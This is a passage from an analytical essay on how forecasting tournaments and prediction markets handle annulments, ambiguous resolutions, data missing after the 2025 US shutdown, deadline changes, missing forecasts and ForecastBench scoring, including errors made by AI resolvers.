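The Kyiv question had the same defect. Because of the uncertainty about February, it could resolve only as Yes or Ambiguous, so the staff could not leave it open until the end of 2022 to see whether more troops arrived. *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) reported that the Metaculus forecast stood at 92% in March, while an almost identical question on Insight, a real-money market, stood at 52%. The only difference in the rules was that Insight required two media sources and Metaculus one, which could hardly explain a 40-point gap. The incentive created by annulment could explain it, because forecasters who believed the probability was 52% and expected nine in ten No outcomes to be annulled would have done best by reporting 92%.

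That match does not prove that forecasters reasoned this way. The two sites had different users, and the Metaculus forecast finished at 25%. That forecast makes no sense for people who knew the question could only resolve Yes or go unscored, so at least by the end, most of them either hadn't noticed the incentive or chose to ignore it.

### Deciding before the question opens

Authors can fix most of these problems with a sentence or two. An author who fears that nobody can prove a No can write that the question resolves Yes if a major news outlet reports the event by a certain date, and No otherwise. This changes the question slightly, from whether users lost $1 million to whether the press reported it, but it makes both answers provable. Metaculus also asks authors, in its *Question writing* guidelines, to consider what happens if their source stops publishing, and how their criteria would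 apply to events they hadn't thought of. It normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

By default, when a question's source disappears or becomes unreliable, Metaculus staff try to replace it with an equivalent, and may annul the question if they cannot. Authors can override this by writing that the question resolves as Ambiguous without the source, or that it tracks the source's figures even if other sources disagree. The choice of source matters because reputable sources can differ a good deal. For example, two estimates of the world's murder rate in 2021 were 5.8 and 5.0 per 100,000 people. A question asking whether the rate exceeded 5.5 would resolve Yes on the first estimate and No on the second.

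A source can also change its methods while a question is open. If the change is minor, Metaculus uses the new figures. If it is substantial, the staff look for figures produced by the old method, then for another source with similar estimates, and annul the question only if they find neither. The staff have to judge what counts as substantial, and they may already know which figure would resolve the question Yes, so a question writer who expects a revision would do better to say in advance which version counts.

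Conditional pairs, such as the two questions about tomorrow's rain, need no such judgement, because Metaculus automatically annuls the branch whose condition is false. For example, one pair in Metaculus' *Taiwan Tinderbox* series was about the loss of Taiwanese semiconductor wafers to an attack, conditional on whether China would put five US corporations on its "unreliable entity list". China did, so Metaculus annulled the "if no" branch.

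Even a planned annulment can waste a lot of work. In October 2022, Metaculus asked whether Russia would use a nuclear weapon on Kyiv before 2024 if it used one somewhere in Ukraine (Metaculus' *Conditional on Russia attacking Ukraine with at least one nuclear weapon* (2022)). The 97 forecasters put the chance at about 4%. Russia used none, so Metaculus annulled the question 14 months after it opened.

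When a question is too important to drop but too complicated to specify fully, its author can name a judge in advance. Metaculus does this with "Resolution Councils". A council is a person or group named in the criteria with authority to choose the resolution that fits best. Metaculus uses them for questions that it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus may appoint a replacement.

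Choosing an arbiter early is easier than finding one after a dispute has begun. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product, for less than $100, by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as regular sales, and the two had to appoint an arbiter.

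### Clarifying an open question

Once a question is open, every clarification affects forecasts that people have already made. Metaculus strongly discourages changes after the opening date and normally records them in both the question and the comments. A good clarification states what a careful reader would already have concluded. If it goes further, some forecasters will have been answering a different question.

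When traders think a vaguely worded prediction market is badly mispriced, some bet before asking its creator what the wording means, according to comments on *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*. They ought to ask first, but if the creator publicly confirms their reading, someone else may see the reply before they do and take the profit. One commenter describes a worse practice, in which a trader notices an ambiguity, bets on the side with the larger payout, and demands a refund if the creator rules the other way.

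A clarification can also create the one-sided incentive that Metaculus tries to avoid. Another commenter, travis, recalls a Manifold market on the winner of the 2024 US presidential election. When Joe Biden withdrew, the creator had stopped using the site and nobody could add Kamala Harris as a candidate. The moderators decided to cancel the market only if Harris won, and changed the title to say so. That was clear and fair to anyone who traded afterwards, but it meant that Donald Trump's price ought to be close to 100%, because he was the only serious candidate left whose victory would count. Anyone who read the price as his chance of becoming president would have been badly misled. Cancelling the market whoever won would have avoided this, but would have left nobody a reason to keep trading.

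### The letter, the intent, a probability or a refund

Organisers do not have to annul a question when the result is unexpected. Suppose the question is again whether a terminal will handle a million containers by the end of June, but this time there is no strike at the port. Ports often count in twenty-foot equivalent units, so a forty-foot container counts as two. The terminal reports 1.1 million units, which turn out to be 650,000 containers. The question's author never said which count applied.

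A forecaster who saw this possibility might have given a 40% chance that the terminal would pass a million on both counts, 30% that it would fall short on both, and 30% that it would pass only in units. The table shows the forecast with the best expected score under each treatment of the split result.

| Treatment of the split result | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| By the letter: No, because a container is a container | 40% |
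| Annulled | 57% |
| Resolved to a probability: counts as 75% Yes | 62.5% |
| By intent: Yes, because the industry counts in units | 70% |

All four are defensible, but the forecaster needs to know which one the organisers will choose. Someone who expects a literal reading and reports 40% is 30 points from the best forecast if the organisers go by intent.

Metaculus follows the exact wording of its resolution criteria whenever it can, and compares them to a legal contract. If two people read the same text carefully and reach different but reasonable conclusions, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. Following the wording makes that less likely, and forecasters don't have to guess what the question writer meant. Even a question's background section normally doesn't affect how it resolves.

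The drawback is that the official answer can contradict what most people would say happened. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a market on US student debt relief at Kalshi, a real-money exchange. The rules required a law or an executive order, but the government announced relief by another route, so traders who had correctly predicted relief lost their money. The commenter adds that technicalities sometimes override clear answers on Metaculus too. In such cases the score partly measures how closely people read the rules, which is useful but isn't the skill most readers of a forecast care about.

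Resolving by intent works well when everyone shares the same intent. On Manifold, one market asked whether the Washington Wizards would win a basketball game in Detroit, but the team playing there that day was the Golden State Warriors. Traders recognised the typo, bid the price up when the Warriors won, and accepted a Yes without complaint, although a literal reading would have produced a No. At Polymarket, a large prediction market, the written rules come first but are interpreted in the spirit that a reasonable participant would have understood at the start, according to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*. The guide also criticises "dispute hunting", in which users contest results that others regard as settled.

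Intent is less helpful when people had different things in mind. A horse called Forte was withdrawn from the 2023 Kentucky Derby on the morning of the race, and two commenters disagreed about how to resolve a market on whether he would win. One thought it was a clear No. The other wanted a refund, as is usual in horse-race betting, where people mostly care which horse is fastest and not whether one drops out. The wording could mean either "Will he run and win?" or "Will he win if he runs?", and both are sensible questions. Organisers can limit such arguments by considering intent only when the text leaves real doubt, but that would not have settled this one.

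Dreev, who wrote the essay, recommends resolving many half-fulfilled questions to a probability. If an event mostly happened, the creator can declare it 75% Yes and pay traders accordingly. The same method works in a tournament, where a forecast r would receive a penalty of (r − 0.75)². The question stays in the record, and forecasters lose less on a near miss than they would under an all-or-nothing ruling. The best forecast is then the average of the possible resolutions, as in the table, rather than simply the chance that the event happens, so forecasters must also guess what number a judge would choose.

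Some creators use the market's own price as that number, which invites manipulation. In dreev's virtual-reality headset example, a trader with enough money could push the price down to 1%. The creator wouldn't buy the headset, the market would resolve at 1%, and the trader would collect almost the full value of the bet. Dreev doubts many people would risk this, because the creator might buy the headset anyway and like it.

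Refunding everyone takes money from people who were right, though traders often ask for it. Suppose a trader buys Yes shares at 40 cents and sells them at 70 cents after good news, making 30 cents a share and keeping no stake in the outcome. If the creator later cancels the market, Manifold reverses both trades and takes the 30 cents back. Dreev writes that this "invariably surprises people". It also weakens the incentive to trade. Another user points out that possible refunds make it harder to write programs that trade on price differences between related markets.

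Dreev still accepts refunds in some cases, such as when the rules promised one under stated conditions, or when the creator changed the criteria after people had bet. Tournament annulments should be limited in much the same way. Annulling a question hurts good forecasters, and the strongest reason to do it anyway is that every possible answer would be unfair to someone who had read the question carefully.

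### Who has the last word

Under its tournament rules, Metaculus decides every resolution "at its sole discretion". Someone has to settle disputes, and Metaculus is better placed to do so than a Manifold creator who has bet on their own market, because Metaculus employees and their close relatives cannot enter its competitions. Metaculus also often explains difficult decisions in the comments, which lets outsiders check whether it treats similar cases alike.

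Procedures that appear neutral can still favour annulment. A comment on *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* says that Manifold's practice is roughly to cancel a disputed market unless three moderators all agree. If each moderator independently had an 80% chance of favouring Yes in a difficult case and otherwise favoured No, all three would agree only 52% of the time. A majority vote would always produce an answer, which would be Yes 90% of the time. Requiring unanimity protects against a bad ruling, but it also gives anyone about to lose a reason to make the case look difficult.

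Metaculus can correct a wrong resolution, but it generally does not change prizes or official placements once it has announced the winners. This is reasonable for prize money, which is hard to take back. But the official ranking may still reflect an error that Metaculus has since corrected, so anyone using an old tournament as evidence of skill should recalculate the scores from the current resolutions.

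### How often questions fail

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, but gives no breakdown by cause. Whether the figure includes conditional pairs matters, because one branch of every pair is annulled once the condition is settled, however well the author wrote it.

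Their own questions came from a system of AI agents that search the web. The agents drafted 14,073 questions in the autumn of 2025, and other agents checked the drafts for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve them. After this filtering and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, covering events up to the end of December. In January an expert forecaster carefully resolved a random 100 of them and annulled three because the necessary data were unavailable. In one case, the cause was the US government shutdown. In the other two, the sources that the question allowed did not publish the required figures.

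From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the questions needed annulment, and conclude that their system matches or exceeds the quality of human-written questions. FutureSearch's summary of the work, *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, also compares the 4% with Metaculus' 8%. The comparison is encouraging but rough. The 4% estimate is based on only three cases, so the plausible range is 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus figure. The machine-written questions were also open for at most three months, which left less time for problems to arise than on Metaculus, where many questions stay open for years.

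An AI system also resolved all 1,499 questions, and it annulled five, or 0.3%. If the expert's 3% holds for the whole set, about 45 questions should have been annulled, and the system gave around 40 of them an answer that the evidence did not support. In the expert's sample, the system annulled one of the three defective questions and gave the other two an unsupported Yes or No.

The system's design helps explain this. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie if they disagreed. All five annulments came from Opus, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled nothing. They disagreed on 131 questions, so the other 1,368 never reached Opus. If all three Gemini agents gave the same unsupported answer, no other model checked it.

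One question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain road-safety grants on its website between mid-October and the end of December. To answer it in January, a resolver had to know what the page had looked like earlier. Opus either found archived copies or concluded that it could not verify the answer, depending on its instructions. Gemini resolved the question based on the current page's "last updated" date, which fell within the period.

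Questions that require proof of a negative were harder still. One was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list under particular executive orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they took a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. That inference works for a US attack on Greenland, which would be widely reported, but not for an entry in a government database. An expert can search the database, but careful checking took the expert an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance, and up to 55 minutes.

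A resolver that rarely annuls can change the ranking of the forecasters it scores. Suppose it resolves 40 defective questions as No when it should have annulled them. A forecaster who said 10% on all of them gets a Brier score of 0.01 on each, and one who said 50% gets 0.25. Averaged over 1,499 questions, the first forecaster's score is better by about 0.006. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat the smaller GPT-5 Mini by the same amount, 0.149 to 0.155. The errors would have to favor GPT-5 unusually consistently to produce that whole gap, but they could easily account for part of it.

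Gemini 3 Pro was also the best forecaster in the test, with a score of 0.134, so it was partly grading itself. Having the same habits as forecaster and resolver could have helped it, but probably not by enough to matter. The expert found four errors in total in 100 resolutions. For errors at that rate to explain Gemini's lead of 0.015 over GPT-5, each would have had to favour Gemini by almost 0.4, roughly the difference between forecasting 30% and 68% on a question scored as No. In a closer contest, it would be harder to defend having one model both compete and resolve the questions.

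The reluctance to annul is also hard to detect. If Bosse and colleagues had relied on their automated resolver to measure question quality, they would have found an annulment rate of 0.3% and concluded that almost nothing was wrong with the questions. They discovered the problem because they paid a person to check 100 random questions, including those on which the agents had all agreed. Checking only the disputed questions would have missed any on which the three Gemini agents made the same mistake.

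## Handling late data, paused questions and missing forecasts

The US federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress had not agreed on its funding. During the shutdown, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures US prices and employment, collected almost no data. Forecasting platforms ask many questions about its figures, so organisers had to decide what to do about figures that were late or would never exist.

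### What the shutdown left unpublished

The Bureau of Labor Statistics cancelled several reports but published some of their figures later. According to its *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations*, it dropped the September report on job openings and published the figures with October's. Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the bureau, explained in Fortune (2025) that the bureau could recover some October figures because employers can supply payroll data later, but that it cannot carry out the household survey behind the unemployment rate after the fact.

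| Figure | What the bureau did |
|---|---|
| September unemployment rate | Published it on 20 November, 48 days late |
| October payrolls | Held them for the November report on 16 December |
| October producer prices | Collected them late, for release on 14 January |
| October unemployment rate | Never collected the data |
| October consumer price index (CPI), all items | Never published it |
| Average CPI for 2025 | Calculated it from 11 months |

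A few components of the October CPI did appear, because they come from sources other than surveys. This complicates a small Manifold market, *CPI data released for October 2025?*, which was to resolve Yes if the bureau officially released "the October 2025 CPI data" by the end of January. Traders put the chance at 10%. The market's creator sensibly made the risk of a missing report a separate question, but the wording left it unclear whether a few components would count.

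The shutdown also affected some figures the bureau did publish. To calculate November's index, the bureau used September's prices as October's and treated October rents as unchanged since April. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* says that this method can understate inflation when prices are rising, and that the effect on rents would last until April 2026. Nobody would annul a question about annual inflation in November, since the bureau published the figure only eight days late. But forecasters who knew how the bureau had replaced the missing data had an advantage over those who only had a view about prices.

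### How Polymarket settled October inflation

Polymarket's rules for its market on annual inflation in October, reproduced by the prediction-market tracking site Struct, relied on the report due on 13 November and had no provision for a missing report. The answer "3.0%" still went on to trade at 99.9 cents on the dollar. Orrery's *Will monthly inflation increase by 0.3% in October?* shows 0.3% reaching 100 cents in a similar market on monthly inflation, and Orrery's *Will monthly inflation increase by 0.5% or more in October?* lists "0.5% or more" as resolved No. The 3.0% and 0.3% figures were September's, the last that the bureau had published, so Polymarket appears to have paid out on September's inflation instead of refunding the traders.

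Polymarket created its November market on the day the October report had been due, and wrote the substitution into the rules. *November Inflation* (2025), a copy of that market, includes the clause, which replaces a missing figure with the one from the latest month with data. The clause soon became relevant because the bureau could not calculate a one-month change for November without an October index. Traders gave a 99% probability to 0.3%, again September's figure.

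A substitute like this can make a forecast almost useless as a guide to the missing figure. On 24 October, the bureau had published September's inflation rate, which was 3.0%. Suppose a trader then thought there was a 90% chance that the October report would never appear, and a 40% chance that it would show 3.0% if it did appear. If the trader expected Polymarket to fall back on September's figure, the best forecast for 3.0% was 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 94%. If the trader expected a refund, the best forecast was 40%.

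The market for inflation-linked securities was better prepared. Bloomberg's *Traders in $7 Trillion Market Turn to Obscure Option to CPI Data* (2025) describes fallback rules that lawyers had written into bond and derivative contracts decades earlier and that nobody had yet needed.

### Waiting, substituting or annulling

If a figure is late but will eventually be published, waiting is usually best, because the delay changes neither the event nor its outcome. Polymarket's market on September unemployment was due to end on 3 October, but under its rules, also on Struct, it would resolve whenever the bureau issued the data, and later revisions would not count.

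*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, keeps updating the answers to questions built from datasets as new data come in. Its scores should therefore end up closer to the truth, but they can change long after the deadline. Either rule is fair if the forecasters know it in advance.

A question's wording can still make it hard to resolve. A question that names "the October employment report" as its source has no answer if read literally, even though the October payroll figures came out in the next report. Using the later report to resolve it doesn't change what anyone was forecasting.

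Organisers who cannot wait for questions to resolve can give provisional scores. ForecastBench's original design scored each forecast on an unresolved prediction-market question by its squared distance from the crowd's latest forecast. If the crowd is well calibrated, these scores rank forecasters in the right order on average, but they make all of them look too good. When the crowd says 50%, a forecast of 50% has a provisional penalty of zero but a final penalty of 0.25, whichever way the question resolves. In general, if the crowd's forecast is c, the provisional score leaves out c(1 − c), the part of the expected penalty that no forecaster can avoid. A newcomer whose questions are mostly open would therefore look better than an equally good forecaster whose questions have mostly resolved.

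If a figure will never be published, the organisers can use a substitute, but there may be several to choose from. Suppose prices rose by 0.4% between September and November. Carrying September's prices forward gives an October rise of 0.0%. Splitting the rise evenly between the two months, as the bureau did for its seasonal adjustments, gives 0.2%. Repeating September's monthly rate, as Polymarket seems to have done, gives 0.3%. If a market has a separate answer for each tenth of a percentage point, different traders get paid depending on which substitute the organisers choose.

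The bureau chose the crude method because it was already documented and built into tested software, whereas "last minute, unvetted judgment" might have looked like manipulation. Tournament organisers are in a similar position once they have seen the forecasts, so a rough rule already written into the question is easier to defend than a cleverer one devised afterwards. If there is no such rule, organisers can reasonably resolve the question when every plausible substitute gives the same answer. October's price rise would be below 1% under all three substitutes, so a question about that threshold could safely resolve.

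The October unemployment rate had no good substitute, so annulment was the remaining option. But a shutdown is a less neutral reason to annul than the funding cut at the port's statistics office. The household survey generally counts furloughed federal workers as unemployed, so the shutdown that prevented the October rate from being measured would probably have raised it too. Promising in advance to annul in a shutdown would therefore have removed a somewhat larger share of the cases in which unemployment rose than of those in which it didn't.

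### Extending a deadline

Moving a deadline does nothing for data that nobody collected. Organisers consider it when the event itself is running late. Suppose a question asks whether a regulator will approve a drug within 26 weeks, and that in each week the chance of approval is 2% if it has not come already. The chance of a Yes is:

1 − 0.98²⁶ = 41%

If the organisers then add six weeks, it becomes:

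1 − 0.98³² = 48%

A forecaster who said 41% gave the right probability for the original question but is now scored on a likelier event. Their expected Brier score is 0.254, compared with 0.249 for someone who said 48%, which was wrong when the question opened. The difference on one question is tiny, but over 100 such questions, about 48 would resolve Yes, and a forecaster who had known the original odds exactly would seem to have underestimated them by seven points.

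Also, extending a deadline can only change a No to a Yes, as would happen here to about 11% of the questions on which approval had not come by week 26. Extensions therefore favour forecasters who lean towards Yes.

The case for extending the deadline is stronger if the process really stopped. If a six-week shutdown stops the regulator from approving anything, only 20 working weeks remain before the original deadline, and the chance of approval falls to 33%. Six extra weeks bring it back to 41%. But a careful forecaster might have allowed for a shutdown from the start. With a one-in-five chance of a shutdown, the right forecast was 0.8 × 41% + 0.2 × 33%, or about 39%. Extending the deadline after the shutdown has begun therefore favours forecasters who ignored that risk.

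A question writer can avoid the problem by asking about 26 weeks in which the regulator is open. If the question wasn't written that way, the organisers can resolve it on its original date and open a second one with a later deadline, so that forecasters can give a probability for each.

### Early and retroactive closure

A question can also end sooner than planned. As with the question about a new Moon landing, the days left after an early Yes count as zero, so forecasters who were right score lower than they would have over the full period. Many would prefer what Metaculus calls retroactive closure, which leaves those days out of the average.

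In this invented example, forecasters predict whether an event will happen within five days, and each day it has a 20% chance of happening if it hasn't already. The honest forecast is 67% on day 1 and falls to 20% by day 5. Metaculus' baseline score for a day is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the right answer, so 50% scores 0 and certainty scores 100. If the event happens on day 2, an honest forecaster scores 43 points for the first day and 24 for the second. Metaculus divides the sum by five, which gives 13 points. With retroactive closure, it would divide by two, which would give 33.

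Giving extra points to someone who was right seems harmless, but a No can never earn them because it always takes the full five days. If the event happens on day 1, that day's forecast makes up the whole score. If the event never happens, it makes up only a fifth. The best forecast on day 1 takes these weights into account:

Weight on Yes = 0.2/1 + 0.16/2 + 0.128/3 + 0.102/4 + 0.082/5 = 0.365

Weight on No = 0.328/5 = 0.066

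Best report = 0.365 / (0.365 + 0.066) = 85%

Each numerator is the chance that the event happens on a given day, or never happens, and each denominator is the number of days in the average. The same calculation gives the best forecast for later days, assuming the event has not happened yet.

| Day | Honest forecast | Best forecast with retroactive closure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 85% |
| 2 | 59% | 72% |
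| 3 | 49% | 56% |
| 4 | 36% | 39% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% |

With retroactive closure, forecasting 85% instead of 67% on day 1 raises that day's expected contribution from 11.6 points to 16.5. Under Metaculus's actual rule, the same exaggeration lowers it from 1.7 points to −1.0.

Retroactive closure is harmless if the timing is unrelated to the answer. Suppose a committee will choose either Lisbon or Oslo to host an event but has not said when it will announce its choice. Metaculus could move the closing time to just before the announcement, because an early announcement is no more likely to favour one city than the other. When timing does affect the answer, Metaculus refuses to close the question retroactively, even if the question's text promises it. This departs from its usual practice of following the written criteria, and the table shows why the exception is justified.

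### When the forecast is missing

Forecasters can also miss questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus released a question every two hours and kept it open for 90 minutes. A bot that crashed for a day could miss a dozen questions and had no way to answer them later.

The effect of scoring a missing forecast as zero depends on the scoring rule. A zero peer score rates the absent forecaster as exactly as good as the others, and a zero baseline score is what they would have earned by forecasting 50%. A zero Brier score is perfect, so a bot that never answered would win.

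The table compares four treatments for a bot with an average Brier score of 0.10 on the questions it answers, assuming that the questions it misses are no harder than the rest. The Brier score for the market's forecast, 0.077, comes from *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench, which calculated it from more than 3,000 resolved questions.

| Treatment of gaps | Bot misses 5% | Bot misses half |
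|---|---|---|
| Penalty of zero | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Left out of the average | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Filled with the market's forecast | 0.099 | 0.088 |
| Filled with 50% | 0.108 | 0.175 |

If a bot's crashes are random, excluding the questions it missed gives the best estimate of its accuracy when it works. But a customer who needs a forecast every morning might reasonably want the crashes to count. Some crashes also aren't random. A bot may run out of time on the questions that need the most research, which are probably harder than average.

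The treatment of gaps also affects when a bot gains by skipping questions on purpose. If gaps are left out, a bot improves its average by skipping any question on which it expects to do worse than usual. If peer scores are summed, it gains by skipping only where it expects to do worse than the other bots. If the organisers fill gaps with 50%, it gains only where it expects to score worse than a 50% forecast, and a bot that believes its own probabilities never expects that.

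### Ranking by sums in the spring 2026 tournament

Metaculus ranked the bots by summed peer scores partly to encourage them to answer more questions and partly because a bot can get a high average by being lucky on a few. This lowered the rankings of futuresearch, which answered 51 of the 297 questions and finished 41st, and winstonBot, which answered 137 and finished 21st despite a top-five average. Tenth place took about 3,750 points. To reach it, futuresearch would have needed to average 74 points per question and winstonBot 27, when the best average in the top ten was 19.

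Smaller gaps in the number of questions answered also affected rank. Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut both averaged 18.3 points, but Atlas answered 290 questions and came second, while Chestnut answered 228 and came fifth.

Metaculus was right to worry about luck. The winner, GreeneiBot2, had a margin of error of ±3.7 points on 288 questions. If its scores had varied as much over only 51 questions, the margin would have been about ±8.8. However, FutureSearch (2026), the company behind futuresearch, later reported that its agent was leading 163 bots in the summer tournament. The agent's spring average may well have reflected skill, although the company could have improved the agent in the meantime.

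The ranking rule also affects one of the tournament's headline results. Metaculus reports that nine of its ten professionals beat every individual bot on the 99 questions they shared. That result depends on summing scores, which counts the 28 questions that Preseen-Chestnut did not answer as zeros. On the 71 it did answer, the bot averaged 23.2, a higher average than six of the ten professionals had. The margin of error is about 12 points, so this is weak evidence that the bot was better than any of them. Metaculus regards its comparison of the two teams as more rigorous. That comparison is also less sensitive to missing forecasts, because a team's forecast combines those of whichever members answered.

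### Coverage and filled-in forecasts on ForecastBench

ForecastBench ranks systems by average score, but it limits how many questions they can skip. According to Dominus, a system needs forecasts for at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the benchmark fills in a forecast of 50% for each missing one.

The original design was more lenient. For missing forecasts, Karger and colleagues entered 50% on dataset questions and the crowd's forecast from the day forecasts were due on market questions. They acknowledged that this might seem too generous to some people, but they did not want entrants to gain an advantage by copying prices from the market websites.

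Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. The rule was so generous that most of them would have done better on market questions by submitting nothing. But it seems to have done little harm in practice, since Karger and colleagues report that the top models answered every question.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Filling in missing forecasts doesn't help when two forecasters answered entirely different questions, as the superforecasters of 2024 and the AI systems of 2026 did. ForecastBench therefore estimates each question's difficulty and subtracts it from the Brier score. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) explains that the method differs between the two types of question.

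For market questions, the adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's, which serves as the measure of difficulty, so lower is better. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Dominus calculates that the superforecasters averaged 0.083 on them and the market 0.100, for an adjusted score of −0.017. The leading AI system, from Cassi AI, scored −0.022 on its own set of questions.

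Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark fits a statistical model in which each penalty is the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. Forecasters who answered both old and new questions link the two sets. A simplified example with invented average scores shows how this works.

| Forecaster | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.08 | – |
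| Older AI model | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Newer AI model | – | 0.11 |

The older model did 0.03 worse on the 2026 questions, so the method treats them as 0.03 harder. This adjusts the newer model's score from 0.11 to 0.08, level with the superforecasters. But if the questions were only 0.01 harder, and the older model did worse mainly because its knowledge was out of date, the newer model's score should be 0.10, clearly behind the superforecasters. ForecastBench reduces this risk by leaving models out of the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. But linking 2024 to 2026 then takes a chain of several models, and each step can add its own error.

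Adjusting the scores is still much better than not adjusting them. Dominus reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier score.

The published numbers need care as well. ForecastBench converts adjusted scores into an index on which 100 is perfect:

Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + average difficulty of all questions))

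Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the average question had become harder, which lowers everyone's index. Their forecasts had not changed, and Dominus found that their adjusted score had not changed either.

### The dispute over the superforecaster comparison

In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April 2026, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, called the comparison "extrapolated, not head-to-head" because the AI systems were answering different questions. After the institute announced in July that AI had probably reached parity, the company's *Not So Fast* added that the human forecasts came from a single round in 2024, in which people worked largely alone and made few updates. It cited research in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals.

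The Forecasting Research Institute had already conceded the main point in 2025, when Bastani and colleagues described the comparison between the superforecasters and GPT-4.5, then the leading model, as "fully extrapolated". In its July announcement, the institute warned that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expected that a round with the same design would merely "reset the clock". That criticism is fair about teamwork, but a new round would at least have people and current AI systems answer the same questions.

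On market questions, differences between the question sets may matter less than the argument implies. Dominus found that forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when the market is unsure, so a set with more of those questions could make whoever answered it look better. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix moved their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The small number of questions is a bigger problem. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' score runs from −0.035 to −0.002, and the gap between them and Cassi's system is only 0.005. If the new round also produces only about 57 resolved market questions, it probably won't be enough to tell whether a gap that small is real.

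## Deciding whether a crisis period counts

Adding questions makes a comparison more reliable only if the questions are reasonably independent. When many of them depend on one event, such as a war or a market crash, the decision to count or exclude that event may determine who wins.

Suppose forecasters A and B answer the same 300 questions. On 240 of them, A averages a Brier score of 0.12 and B averages 0.15. The other 60 all depend on whether a war breaks out. The war does break out, and on those 60 questions A averages 0.40 and B averages 0.25.

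| Treatment of the 60 war questions | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted in full | 0.176 | 0.170 | B |
| Dropped | 0.120 | 0.150 | A |
| Weighted as one question | 0.121 | 0.150 | A |

Counting all 300 questions measures accuracy per question on this list. That suits someone who had to act on every forecast, because each of the 60 bad forecasts about the war can do separate damage even if they share a cause. Dropping the war questions measures accuracy on everything except the war. Giving them the combined weight of one question measures accuracy per event, which is a better guide to skill if all 60 answers came from a single judgement about the war.

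A saves 240 × 0.03 = 7.2 penalty points on the ordinary questions and loses 0.15 on each war question, so B comes out ahead only if the war counts for more than 48 questions. A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that n correlated ones are worth:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two questions in how far they favour one forecaster over the other. At a modest correlation of 0.2, the 60 war questions count as about five independent questions. They would count as 48 only if the correlation were about 0.004, which is practically zero.

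That formula is about evidence of skill, but a user may care more about consequences. Given these scores, B is the better choice if more than one in six of the questions that matter to the user will come from a crisis like this one. But a single war is not enough to estimate that share or to show that B would also do better in the next crisis.

### The arguments for and against leaving it out

The best argument for leaving the war out is that its 60 questions were nearly a single draw. In the simplest case, they all resolve Yes if the war starts and No if it doesn't, and each forecaster gives one probability for all of them. A's score of 0.40 then corresponds to a forecast of 37%, and B's 0.25 to a forecast of 50%. If there had been no war, A would have scored 0.135 on these questions and B 0.25 again, and A would have won overall with 0.123 to B's 0.170.

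B deserves some credit for giving the war a higher chance than A did. But the war was only 1.36 times as likely on B's forecast as on A's, and asking about it 60 times doesn't make it stronger evidence. B's score of 0.25 is also the usual benchmark for no skill.

The main argument against excluding the crisis period is that the crisis may be the reason people wanted forecasts. An aid agency deciding where to store food, or a bank deciding how much capital to hold, may gain little from A's small advantage in ordinary times and lose a great deal from A's errors in a war.

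Excluding the war questions only when there is a war also treats the two outcomes unequally. Without the war, the 60 questions would have been just as closely related, and A would have gained from all of them at once, yet hardly anyone proposes dropping a year because it was luckily calm. The exclusion lets A gain from forecasting peace when peace holds and lose nothing when war comes, much like the forecaster in the earlier example who always gave a market shock a 0% chance.

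The single-draw argument therefore supports instead grouping related questions before they resolve and giving each group a fixed weight. If the war questions together count as one question, A's overall score is 0.121 if there is a war and 0.120 if there isn't, while B's is 0.150 either way. The score remains proper because the weight doesn't depend on the outcome. But forecasters then have little reason to work hard on the war questions. Organisers who care about the war could give the group a larger weight, such as ten, as long as they choose it beforehand.

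### How a bold entrant tops a short benchmark

Suppose another entrant, C, matches A on the ordinary questions but says 90% on every war question. C scores 0.098 overall and wins easily because the war happens, but would have scored 0.258 and come last without it. If the true chance of war was 37%, A's forecast was exactly right, but C still had a 37% chance of winning. An entrant who said 10% on every war question would have had a 63% chance of beating both A and C.

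Paleka and colleagues work through a similar example with coins. A hidden fair coin determines whether every coin in a long series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. One bold forecaster always says two-thirds and another always says one-third. A calibrated forecaster always says one-half, which is the right probability for someone who cannot see the hidden coin. The bold forecaster who guessed right has an expected log score of −0.64 per flip, the calibrated one −0.69, and the other bold one −0.87. Before anyone tosses the hidden coin, each bold forecaster's expected score is about −0.75, so honestly reporting one-half gives the best expected score. In a long enough series, however, the calibrated forecaster will almost certainly lose to one of the bold ones.

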